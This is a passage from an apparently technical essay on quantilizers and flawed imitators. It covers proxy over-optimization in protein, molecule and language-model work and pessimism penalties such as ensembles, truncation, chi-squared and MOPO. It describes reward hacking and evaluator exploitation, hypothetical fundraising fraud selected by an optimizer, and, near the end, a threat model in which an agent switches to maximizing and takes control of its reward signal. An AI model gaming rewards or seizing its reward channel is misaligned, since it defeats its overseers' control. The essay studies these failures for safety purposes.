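Of the 72 selected enzymes, 53 (74%) were active. Johnson and colleagues also tested 72 sequences that had failed the first two steps but were about as similar to natural enzymes as the selected ones, and 30 of these (42%) were active. In the first round, two of 72 had worked, which suggests that better data and sampling made a large difference before any selection. Selection then added another large improvement, though it would look somewhat smaller against the networks' unfiltered output, which also includes sequences that would pass.

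Both scores in the filter came from learned models, but selecting on them did not fill the sample with sequences those models overrated. This is probably because the scores were informative and measured different things, and because the selection among the final 200 was mild. Johnson and colleagues chose the two scores after checking how well 20 measures separated active from inactive enzymes in the second round. The confidence of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, was useful for one family and hardly better than chance for the other.

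The same approach failed with lysozymes, enzymes that break down bacterial cell walls. Johnson and colleagues generated lysozymes with ProGen, a general protein language model, and tested 36 that passed the filter and 36 that didn't. None of the 72 showed activity. The researchers suspect that both the generator and the scoring models needed further training on each lysozyme family.

A generative model can also produce working proteins with little help from a predictor. The review *Machine Learning-Guided Protein Engineering* describes work by Russ and colleagues, who used a statistical model of natural sequences to generate 1,618 versions of an enzyme that bacteria need to grow. About 30% of these versions restored growth in bacteria that lacked the enzyme.

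### Sequences optimized against AlphaFold2

The clearest laboratory failure of a predictor came from a search with no generative model to constrain it. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) designed proteins whose copies join into rings. They started from a random sequence and repeatedly changed it, favoring changes that made AlphaFold2 more confident and the predicted ring more symmetrical. Within a few hundred steps, the search usually found a sequence with a confidently predicted structure.

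Wicky and colleagues tried to produce 150 of these proteins in bacteria. Almost none dissolved in useful amounts, and the median yield was 9 mg per liter of culture. None of the few that partly dissolved had both the intended number of copies and the expected type of structure. Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which AlphaFold2 gives high confidence scores despite their unrealistic physical properties.

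They then kept the predicted shapes and replaced the sequences. ProteinMPNN, a model trained on known proteins to choose amino acids that fit a given shape, generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and AlphaFold2 checked them. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 were produced at high levels, with a median yield of 247 mg per liter. Fifty had about the right size, and further measurements confirmed the intended number of copies for at least 21. The companion paper by Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022), *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, reports 73 soluble proteins instead of 71.

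Because the shapes stayed the same, the original sequences must have caused most of the failures. ProteinMPNN supplied the missing model of realistic sequences, and the amount of selection also fell, from hundreds of rounds of mutation to a choice among at most 48 draws. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

A second structure predictor could have revealed the problem before any laboratory work. When Wicky and colleagues ran the sequences through an updated version of RoseTTAFold, it gave low-confidence predictions for most of the originals but successfully predicted almost all the redesigned ones.

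The problem also arises with physics-based scoring. Dauparas and colleagues redesigned a set of ring-shaped proteins originally made with Rosetta, which scores sequences by estimating physical energies. The share that dissolved rose from 40% to 88%, and the share with the intended number of copies rose from zero to 27.7%.

Searching against a structure predictor doesn't always fail so completely. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes* describes earlier work with a different predictor, in which 62 of 129 designs dissolved and had the expected type of structure. Keeping much of a known protein may also help. *Diversifying de novo TIM barrels by hallucination* reports a search that inserted two or three helices (coiled segments) into short loops of an existing protein, with ProteinMPNN helping to choose the sequences. All six tested designs dissolved.

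But one round of redesign may not be enough. In *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, neither the optimized sequence nor two first-round redesigns produced detectable protein, but six of eight sequences from later rounds did.

### Selection in 2025 and 2026

Strong selection can work very well when the score measures the desired property. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested whether proteins selected by different criteria showed binding. Of 100 designs selected with a score for function, the laboratory could produce 96, and 80 of those showed binding. Of 93 selected for confidence in their predicted structure, it could produce 90, but only 15 of those showed binding. In a third group, from a method called co-generation, 47 of the 76 proteins produced showed binding.

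Nearly all the confidence-selected proteins could be produced, so the generative model wasn't the main problem. The confidence score was a poor guide to binding, even if it predicted structure accurately. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (2026) warns that such scores are proxies for structural accuracy, not biological activity.

The generator and the predictor can also share an error. *TheBioCollection* (2026) describes a language model that, before further training on biological data, mostly produced repetitive protein sequences such as QVQVQ. Structure predictors can assign high confidence to such sequences, possibly because the sequences match memorized local patterns. Selecting for confidence would therefore have kept the generator's errors. After the further training, the score for avoiding these sequences, which has a maximum of 1, rose from about 0.05 to 0.93 for single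 proteins and 1.00 for binders.

In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), the policy exploited a flaw in the reward. The reward favored crystals with lower energy than known materials made of the same elements, and the policy learned to score well by generating single-element crystals. The researchers stopped this by penalizing all such crystals, and they withheld the reward when there were too few known materials for a reliable comparison. One version of their reward raised the share of crystals that met a benchmark for stability and novelty from 13.4% to 39.3%. The reward and the benchmark share some components, so part of this gain may be circular.

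*PairIT* (2026) describes a system that starts from a known molecule and looks for a better one. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting molecule, training ended with molecules that the property predictor wrongly scored highly and that had almost nothing in common with the original. On a task about crossing the blood-brain barrier, the share of outputs that were valid, new and improved fell to zero. Adding the penalty restored similarity while keeping predicted activity high.

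The penalty compares each candidate with a real molecule, whereas a KL penalty compares a policy with a learned model. A molecule that the generative model wrongly rates as realistic still has to resemble the original, so the model's errors can't weaken the penalty. However, the search may miss good molecules that look very different from the original.

Reviewers still regard these problems as unsolved. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) lists exploitation of the evaluator as an open challenge, and *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering* says generative models often produce enzymes that look plausible on a computer but don't fold or function.

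### Failed molecules and harmful actions

In protein design, a high failure rate can be acceptable. Only one in six of the proteins selected for structural confidence showed binding, but a laboratory that tested 20 such proteins would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that binds. The failures would waste some time and materials. When an AI system acts on its selections without testing them, a single error could be enough to do serious harm. If 1% of its selected actions are errors, it has an 18% chance of making at least one error in 20 decisions.

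Designers can also run their quickest tests first. Software instantly rejects strings that don't describe a molecule, a second predictor takes a little longer to screen the rest, and only the remaining candidates go to the laboratory. Some of this is possible for imitated human actions, since a person or another model can review an action before the system takes it. But no software can check an action for harm as reliably as it can check whether a string describes a molecule, and trying the action may cause the harm that the test is meant to detect.

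The enzyme study's problem with its training data could easily occur in records of human behavior. Suppose records of volunteers' fundraising include the letters they sent but not the phone calls in which they asked permission. An imitator would learn to send the letters without asking, and would look accurate when tested against the same records. Johnson and colleagues found their mistake partly because they ran the same tests on natural enzymes as on the generated ones. Designers of an imitator could have reviewers judge recorded human actions alongside the imitator's, without telling them which is which. If the recorded actions also look harmful or incomplete, the records may be missing something important.

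A low probability under the demonstrator is less of a warning in design than in imitating people. Wicky and colleagues' successful proteins had sequences unrelated to natural ones, and evolution may never have produced anything like them. Designers want such departures, and they use the generative model mainly to avoid proteins that can't be made. When people avoid an action, they often have a good reason. An imitator that overestimates the action's probability hides that warning, and there may be no easy test to replace it.

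## Penalizing the imitator's uncertainty before selecting

When an imitator has little training data about an action, its prediction is a guess, but a quantilizer treats it like any other prediction. One remedy, which researchers call pessimism, is to replace m(a) before selecting with l(a), a deliberately low estimate of how often people take the action. For example, if several imitators predict different frequencies for volunteers sending forged invoices, l(a) could be the lowest of those predictions.

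### What a lower estimate guarantees

Suppose that l(a) never exceeds h(a), and that it adds up to L over all actions. L is at most 1, and 1 − L is the probability that the designer isn't confident enough to assign to anything. Dividing l(a) by L gives a proper distribution to use as the base. A quantilizer with this base satisfies

Q(a) ≤ l(a)/(qL) ≤ h(a)/(qL),

and multiplying by the cost c(a) and summing gives

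Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/(qL)) Σ h(a)c(a).

The expected cost is again at most a fixed multiple of the human's, which a quantilizer based on m can't guarantee. With q = 0.01 and L = 0.8, the multiple is 125, compared with 100 for a perfect imitator. Raising q to 0.0125 brings the multiple back to 100. If people never take an action, l(a) has to be zero, so the quantilizer never selects that action, no matter how high its score or how small q is.

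The guarantee weakens gradually if l(a) is sometimes too high. If l(a) is never more than k times h(a), the multiple becomes k/(qL). If l still assigns a total of ε′ to actions that nobody takes, those actions make up at most ε′/(qL) of the selections. Instead of rescaling, a system can let a person decide with probability 1 − L, which brings the multiple back to about 1/q. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help in this way.

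### Five imitators and two errors

The simplest way to get l(a) is to train several imitators with different random seeds and take the lowest probability that any of them gives the action. In the table below, five imitators predict how volunteers will raise money for the school. The actions are listed from highest to lowest proxy utility, and the figures are percentages. Zeros stand for negligible probabilities.

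| Action | Human | Five imitators | Average | Minimum | Minimum, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send forged invoices | 0 | 2.4, 0, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Send an appeal about an invented sick pupil | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Ask a local firm to match donations | 2 | 3, 1, 2, 0.5, 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Hold an auction | 10 | 10, 9, 11, 8, 12 | 10 | 8 | 8.6 |
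| Hold a bake sale | 88 | 84.1, 89.5, 86.4, 91, 84 | 87 | 84 | 90.3 |

A quantilizer at q = 1% that uses the average of the five imitators' probabilities sends forged invoices half the time and the false appeal the other half. With the minimum, it stops sending forged invoices, because four of the five imitators give them little or no probability. All five make the same mistake about the false appeal, so the quantilizer still sends it 54% of the time. It asks a local firm the other 46%.

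The false appeal has become slightly more common, up from 50%. The minima add up to only 93%, so rescaling raises every surviving probability by a factor of 1/0.93, including that of the shared error. Taking the minimum also cut the probability of asking a local firm, a good idea that 2% of volunteers have, to a quarter of its true value. If one imitator had not learned this idea at all, the quantilizer could never have chosen it.

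L can be much lower when the imitators have many actions to disagree about. Suppose people choose among a large number of equally common actions, and each imitator's log-probabilities have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one before rescaling. A single imitator then overestimates 31% of the actions, while the minimum of five overestimates only 0.3%. But L falls to about 0.23, so at q = 1% the multiple 1/(qL) rises from 100 to about 430.

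Long texts are even harder. If the designer takes the minimum at each token and the minima always add up to 0.99, L for a 500-token text is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. At q = 1%, the multiple is then around 15,000.

### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian imitator has a probability distribution over h(a), and l(a) can be a low percentile of that distribution, such as the 5th. This removes some errors that a Bayesian average leaves. In the earlier example of misleading appeals, the average was 0.5%, but the 5th percentile is zero, because the imitator is 99% sure that no volunteer sends them.

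With a sound prior, the 5th percentile still works as a lower bound after selection. For every action, the posterior chance that h(a) is below l(a) is at most 5%. So if the quantilizer selects using only the training records and a fixed proxy, l(a) is too high for at most 5% of its choices on average. This is true for any q, even if the errors aren't independent of utility.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so developers approximate it, for example with an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a single network on each run and treats the variation in its output as uncertainty. The 5% guarantee doesn't automatically hold for either approximation.

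### Cutting off small probabilities

Truncation needs only one model and is common in text generation. At each step, the system discards words whose predicted probability is below some cutoff, then rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why this might remove a model's errors. They treat a language model as a mixture

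m = λh + (1 − λ)u,

where u spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. They argue that maximum likelihood training encourages some of this spreading. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, λ = 0.8, and a u that never exceeds the uniform probability by more than 10%, a word that people would never use gets a probability below one in 200,000. Any cutoff above that removes all such words.

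Even a few of these words can ruin a text. Hewitt and colleagues mixed a uniform distribution into a model that predicts each word from the previous four. The output was readable until the model drew a word it had never seen in that position. The model then had to predict the next word from an unfamiliar context, and the text turned to nonsense.

A cutoff also discards some words that people would write. Hewitt and colleagues describe choosing a cutoff as a tradeoff between losing the probability of those words and keeping probability that the model has misplaced on others. After the word "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96%. The popular top-p method, which keeps the most likely words until their total probability reaches a set level such as 95%, would then allow only "Trump". Their alternative discards a word only if its probability is both below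 a fixed cutoff and low given how uncertain the model is about the next word. People found the long documents it produced more plausible.

The forged invoices have a probability of 0.5%, far higher than a uniform background would give them, so they don't fit this model of error. A cutoff high enough to remove them would also remove thousands of ordinary actions. The mixture assumes that the imitator spreads its uncertainty evenly over all actions, but many errors come from generalization, which puts probability on actions that resemble what people do.

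Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, justify cutoffs without assuming a uniform background. Suppose the model never underestimates any word by more than a factor of e^δ. All the words other than a then have a total probability of at least e^(−δ)(1 − h(a)) under the model, which leaves

m(a) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)(1 − h(a)) ≤ h(a) + τ, where τ = 1 − e^(−δ).

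If m(a) is above τ, then h(a) must be above zero, so a cutoff at τ keeps only words that people sometimes use.

"Sometimes" is too weak for a quantilizer. If τ is 0.5%, an action with m(a) = 0.6% passes the cutoff and keeps its 0.6%, even though h(a) may be only 0.1%, or much less if m(a) is just above the cutoff. The same inequality suggests subtracting τ instead:

l(a) = max(m(a) − τ, 0),

which never exceeds h(a) and so satisfies the condition for the 1/(qL) guarantee.

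In the forged invoices example, the imitator gives every ordinary action 0.995 times its true probability. This makes τ equal to 0.5%, and subtracting it removes the invoices. With nine ordinary actions, each with a probability above 0.5%, L is still about 95%. But with a thousand equally common ones, each has a probability of about 0.1%, so subtraction removes everything and L is zero.

In practice, nobody knows δ. Finlayson and colleagues trace part of the error to the softmax bottleneck. A network computes tens of thousands of word probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every possible distribution. Once training has minimized the loss, the true distribution must agree with the model's on certain weighted sums, which the final layer determines. Their test checks whether any distribution that agrees on those sums gives a word zero probability. If none does,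 people must sometimes use the word, so the test keeps it. The test can reject a likely word while keeping a less likely one, which no cutoff can do. In pilot studies, it improved text when the model was choosing among few options. But it covers only errors that the bottleneck causes, and not others, such as the model having learned the wrong thing about what volunteers do.

### Penalties on the objective

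Designers can also leave m(a) unchanged and subtract a penalty from the proxy utility. If u(a) measures how much the imitators disagree about an action, the quantilizer can rank actions by U(a) − λu(a). The penalty has to be large compared with the gaps between scores. The forged invoices bring in £6,000 more than the next-best action, so a penalty of £5,000 still ranks them first, whereas setting l(a) to zero removes them whatever they score.

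More often, designers penalize a policy π for departing from the base m. Let w(a) = π(a)/m(a) be how many times likelier an action is under the policy than under the base. Each unit of the policy's probability adds log w to the KL penalty and w to the chi-squared penalty. When w rises from 10 to 1,000, the KL term only triples, from 2.3 to 6.9, while the chi-squared term grows a hundredfold. The KL penalty therefore does little to stop a policy from further raising the probability of an action it already makes far too likely.

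*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares how much more likely than the base policy each penalty lets the best policy make an action. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight β, a KL penalty allows a ratio of up to about e^(R/β). With a penalty that adds the chi-squared and KL divergences, the limit is about 1 + R/β, up to a constant. When R/β is 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. The chi-squared penalty works somewhat like the quantilizer's cap of 1/q.

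It also limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the proxy. If the proxy's root-mean-square error is s over the base's outputs, its average error over the policy's outputs is at most

s√(1 + χ²(π‖m)).

A small KL divergence gives no comparable limit. Raising an event's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, as in the heavy-tailed example, adds only 0.013 nats of KL divergence but gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000.

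Huang, Zhan and colleagues built this penalty into a training method for language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Their version replaces log w in DPO's objective with w + log w, which takes one line of code. They prove that the trained model's shortfall in reward relative to any other policy shrinks as √(C/n), where n is the number of pairs and C measures how well the base covers that policy. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the policy that the base covers worst. The best β for their version depends on quantities that the developer can't observe, and the constants in its guarantee grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty in their pessimistic alternative to best-of-n.

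In experiments with traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language models, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared penalty often achieved higher true reward than KL and was less sensitive to its weight. Their version compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, not just which actions they choose once there. It can therefore detect when small changes in a policy's choices add up to very different situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the penalty Laidlaw and colleagues derive is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the penalty by about two-thirds.

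None of these penalties corrects the imitator, because they all measure distance from m, not from h. A designer who wants both kinds of protection can replace m with the rescaled l when measuring the divergence. If l(a) is zero, giving action a any positive probability makes the divergence infinite.

### Molecule search with an uncertain decoder

The closest test of penalizing a generative model's uncertainty comes from chemistry. In *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021) searched the latent space of a VAE, where some points decode into invalid or unrealistic molecules. They estimated the decoder's uncertainty at each point the search proposed and rejected points whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the values for training molecules.

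The measure separates model uncertainty from ordinary randomness. It samples many versions of the decoder with dropout, computes the entropy of their average prediction, and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. If five versions each assign all their probability to a different molecule, the result is log 5, or 1.61 nats. If all five split their probability evenly between the same two molecules, the result is zero because their predictions are identical, and the even split counts as ordinary randomness.

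They first searched for arithmetic expressions that matched a target formula. Rejecting uncertain points raised the share of valid expressions from 77% to 98% and brought the best ones closer to the target. They then searched for molecules with a high score, which rewarded dissolving in oil rather than water and penalized large rings and difficulty of synthesis. Wider bounds let the search move further from the training data.

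| Search bounds | Valid molecules, no penalty | Valid molecules, uncertain points rejected | Best score, no penalty | Best score, uncertain points rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 33% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 11% | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 1% | 5% | 10.3 | 27.6 |

Rejecting uncertain points helped at every distance, improving scores as well as validity. But 95% of the candidates from the widest search were still invalid. The quality of the uncertainty estimate also mattered. A measure that needed less computation, and treated the characters in a candidate's text as independent, worked about as well on the short arithmetic expressions but barely improved validity for molecules.

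Another experiment used a decoder that produces only valid molecules, so Notin and colleagues checked the results with filters that chemists use to remove unstable or impractical compounds. Without a penalty, the search reached an average top-ten score of 17.0, but only 1% of those molecules passed the filters. With the penalty, the average fell to 6.0 and 89% passed. The best score among molecules that passed rose from 1.2 to 7.7. When the search instead rejected points with low probability under the VAE's prior, 82% of the molecules passed, but the best of them scored only 3.0. Penalizing uncertainty worked better because the decoder still works at some low-probability points.

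These experiments reject latent points outright, whereas a quantilizer with a lowered base reduces the probability of each output. They also do not correct the proxy's faults, such as its unlimited reward for dissolving in oil.

### Penalties on learned dynamics

Offline reinforcement learning offers more evidence, although its uncertain model predicts the environment rather than a demonstrator. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts λu(s,a) from the reward at each simulated step, where u(s,a) estimates the dynamics model's error. If u is never below the true error and λ is large enough, any policy's penalized reward is a lower bound on its real reward. The real reward of the policy that maximizes penalized reward then falls short of any other policy's by at most 2λ times the total u that the other policy encounters.

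This has the same structure as the 1/(qL) guarantee and requires an equally demanding assumption. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ and set u to the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts. This choice of u has no such guarantee.

MOPO's penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 datasets for simulated robots, compared with MBPO, the method it builds on. On the other dataset, which came from a one-legged robot controlled by a mix of expert and weaker policies, MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and plain imitation 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance present in its data.

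A policy trained with a penalty can still learn new behavior. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to jump using only recordings of policies that had learned to run. Their method, MOPO, averaged 4,017 points, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for MBPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later adapted this penalty for real robots.

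In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use a hard limit instead. They train four dynamics models and end the simulation with a large negative reward if any two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Policies trained this way improved steadily, and their simulated reward never exceeded their real reward by much. Without the limit, performance on three of four robots could drop quickly after a few hundred updates.

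MOReL averaged 64.4 across the 12 datasets, and MOPO averaged 36.6. MOReL scored 108.7 on the one-legged robot's mixed data, so pessimism itself doesn't explain MOPO's failure there. The comparison doesn't show that hard limits are better, because the two systems also differ in how they train the policy, among other things. Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets a policy pass briefly through uncertain states when the gain is worth it.

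If Sims and colleagues are right that such penalties work largely by accident, the gains on these benchmarks are weaker evidence about model error than they first seem.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tested pessimism on language models mainly by applying it to the proxy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five reward models instead of one. The five had the same training data and pretrained network but different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold score. In some runs, the researchers made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human judges.

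They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, the gold score didn't decline when they used the minimum or the variance penalty. It did decline when they used the average with noisy labels, since one reward model's large mistake can raise an answer's average enough for it to be selected. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

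The decline was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance delayed it, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five networks from scratch with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on the outputs that selection favored. Two reward models from different pretrained networks ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time.

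The ensembles helped more when their reward models started from different pretrained networks. On a summarization task with best-of-n, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared a pretrained network raised this to 87.3%, and one with five different pretrained networks raised it to 90%. Averaging the members' scores did about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, and taking the minimum was usually worse.

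But even the most diverse ensembles had errors in common, and reinforcement learning exploited them:

- A chat assistant began writing about half its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
- Summaries roughly doubled in length when the reward measured quality.
- Summaries became shorter and left out numbers when the reward measured factual accuracy.

All the reward models favored these changes, so the ensemble detected no uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. There, models with similar training can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout to have the same weakness.

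The two studies agree that ensembles help and that reinforcement learning can still exploit errors despite them. Coste and colleagues' larger gains may be partly due to their synthetic judge, a pretrained reward model, which may be easier to approximate than human judgment. Later researchers have looked for ensembles that need less computation and have more varied members. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles whose members share most of one network, methods that average the parameters of several models, and methods that assign different specialists to different prompts. Sharing a network saves computation but probably makes the members share more errors.

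For a quantilizer, these results bear most directly on U(a). They also suggest that training an ensemble of imitators with different seeds would remove errors like the forged invoices in the table, but would do little about errors that come from the data, such as habits learned from fiction or missing records of volunteers asking permission before they send letters. The imitators would usually share those errors because they start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same demonstrations.

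### Lost skills and surviving errors

Pessimism works worst when imitators are uncertain about good actions. Strong chess players sometimes choose moves that an imitator rates as unlikely, and the probabilities from several imitators would probably differ more for those moves than for routine ones. Taking the minimum would further lower probabilities that were already too low. Like any underestimate, this makes the quantilizer less useful but not less safe.

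Developers can't detect this loss from L alone. Suppose L is 0.97 and the missing 3% consists of the most skilled things people do. The limit on harm is then almost as good as with a perfect imitator, but a quantilizer at q = 1% selects only from mediocre actions. Developers can look for this loss by checking which held-out human actions have an l(a) of nearly zero, and whether experts took them.

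Selection also favors any errors the penalty missed. Suppose pessimism removes nine-tenths of an error mass of 0.5% and leaves L at 0.9. The surviving errors make up 0.056% of the rescaled base. At q = 1%, contamination is at most 5.6%, compared with 50% without the penalty, but at q = 0.1% it can still reach 56%. Unless l(a) is below h(a) everywhere, a penalty only means that selection must be stronger before errors fill the selected actions.

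Even if the imitators are independent, they will all make some of the same errors by chance. If each of five imitators has a 10% chance of greatly overestimating a particular bad action, all five will overestimate one bad action in 100,000. Among a million possible bad actions, about ten will pass, and those with high proxy scores will end up in the top set. Adding more imitators would exclude most of these actions but would also lower L.

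Held-out human records can expose some of these failures. The top set has a total of qL under l, so if l(a) never exceeds h(a), people must act within the top set at least qL of the time. In the example with five imitators, that is at least 93 times in 10,000 records at q = 1%. The records would contain about 172 such cases, so the test would miss the false appeal. This is because the top set also includes asking local firms for help, which volunteers do much more often than the minimum predicts. At q = 0.5%, the top set contains only the false appeal, so the records should contain about 47 cases but would contain none. Developers therefore need to run the test at several values of q, including some smaller than the one they plan to use.

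## When selection over a flawed imitator becomes ordinary optimization

A quantilizer whose choices consist mostly of the imitator's errors may seem no better than an ordinary optimizer. That complaint can mean three things, and they differ greatly in how dangerous they are:

- The system acts like a full maximizer and takes whichever action has the highest proxy utility.
- It acts like a quantilizer over the imitator's errors, choosing at random among the higher-scoring things that people would almost never do.
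- It still mostly does what people would do, but causes more harm than it would with a perfect imitator.

All three can be true of the same imitator at different values of q. Suppose the fundraising imitator assigns a total probability of 0.5% to three kinds of fraud, and the proxy ranks all of them above every honest action.

| q | Forged invoices (imitator: 0.05%) | Invented sick pupil (0.15%) | Exaggerated debts (0.30%) | Honest actions (99.5%) |
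|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 10%, the system has lost only some of its safety. At 0.5%, it commits fraud every time but still chooses which fraud at random. At 0.05%, forged invoices alone fill the top set, and the system becomes a maximizer.

### A quantilizer over errors

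The mixture model writes the imitator as m = (1 − ε)h + εe, where e is the distribution of its errors. Suppose people never take the erroneous actions, the proxy ranks all of them above every human action, and q is at most ε. Going down the ranking, the quantilizer reaches a total probability of q before it gets to any human action, so the top set S contains only errors. For an action in S,

Q(a) = m(a)/q = εe(a)/q = e(a)/(q/ε).

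This is the formula for a quantilizer with e as its base and q/ε as its fraction. S is also the correct top set for that quantilizer, because the ranking is the same and a set with probability q under m has probability q/ε under e. An action that straddles the boundary is cut at the same point in both cases. In the table, q = 0.1% gives a fraction of 0.1/0.5, or 20%. Forged invoices make up 10% of the errors and the sick pupil 30%, so the top 20% is half forged invoices and half the sick pupil.

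The formula no longer contains the human distribution h, so predicting honest fundraising more accurately would make no difference unless it also lowered ε. The expected harm is at most ε/q times the average harm of the errors, or five times in this example.

When some human actions outrank some errors, the result is a blend. Let C be the contamination, εe(S)/q. Then for actions in S,

Q(a) = (1 − C)·h(a)/h(S) + C·e(a)/e(S).

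With probability 1 − C, the system acts like a quantilizer over human behavior with fraction h(S), and with probability C, like a quantilizer over errors with fraction e(S). In the earlier example with normally distributed utilities, ε = 0.001 and q = 0.001, the system samples from the top 0.06% of human behavior with 60% probability and from the top 40% of errors with 40% probability.

### What full maximization takes

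Let A* be the set of actions that share the highest score, and let m(A*) be the total probability the imitator gives them. A quantilizer ranks these actions first, so if m(A*) is at least q, it always takes one of them, as a full maximizer would. Otherwise, it takes one of them with probability m(A*)/q.

A q below ε doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the misplaced 0.5% is spread equally over a thousand frauds with different scores. At q = 0.1%, the quantilizer chooses uniformly at random among the 200 highest-scoring frauds, so it picks the top one only 0.5% of the time. It would always pick the top one only if q fell to 1 in 200,000.

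For a detailed plan, the required q may be far too small to reach. If the imitator gives each of the 1,000 words in the best plan a probability of one in ten, the plan's probability is 10^−1000. But A* may contain many plans. If the proxy gives its top score to any plan that ends with a powerful optimizer in control, the probabilities of all such plans add up, however they are worded.

The case for collapse therefore needs a reason why an imitator would give maximizing behavior much more probability than its details suggest. Cohen and colleagues' reason is that such behavior can be simple to describe.

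### Simple behavior in new situations

Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian predictor. It gives every computer program that could have generated the recorded human actions a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It then updates these weights on the records. This scheme, known as Solomonoff induction, isn't computable, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

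Suppose the records of fundraising contain no day on which it snowed in July. Take any program p that predicts the volunteers well, and build a second program, p′, as follows:

1. Until it snows in July, behave exactly like p.
2. After that, do whatever maximizes the money raised.

The second program is Δ bits longer than p, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of p. Both programs made the same predictions about every recorded action, so the records can't lower the second program's weight relative to p. The same construction works for every program, so when it does snow in July, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that start maximizing. The imitator therefore gives maximizing behavior at least that much probability, even if no volunteer would ever behave that way.

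A policy that switches to maximizing at that point has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ log 2, or about 0.69Δ nats. Δ is the total number of bits needed to describe the new event, the utility function, a number that sets how close to optimal the policy must get, and a fixed amount of code for planning. Cohen and colleagues state a limit about twice as large, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the divergence is at most 693 nats over the rest of the agent's life. Over a million tokens, that is about 0.0007 nats per token, which a developer monitoring the per-token figure would hardly notice.

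More demonstrations make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but they barely change this limit. They affect it only by making the simplest new event harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event. The trillionth step, for example, is new when it arrives but has a short description. An agent with a KL budget can also wait for such an event without using any of the budget, as long as it imitates until then.

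Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent's reward is only a proxy, that the agent can get nearly maximal reward permanently only by unsafe means, such as taking control of its reward signal, and that it is capable enough to discover this. Without these assumptions, the theorem still shows that the KL limit is weak, but not that the resulting behavior is catastrophic.

A mild quantilizer can still keep maximizing behavior very unlikely. At q = 0.1%, it multiplies the imitator's probability of that behavior by at most 1,000, so if that probability is as low as 2^−1000, it stays negligible. But the theorem gives only a lower limit on the imitator's probability, so it can't show that any particular q is safe. Repeated selection weakens the protection further. At q = 10% per decision, the factors multiply to more than 2^1000 after about 300 decisions, and the cap no longer limits the probability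 of maximizing behavior.

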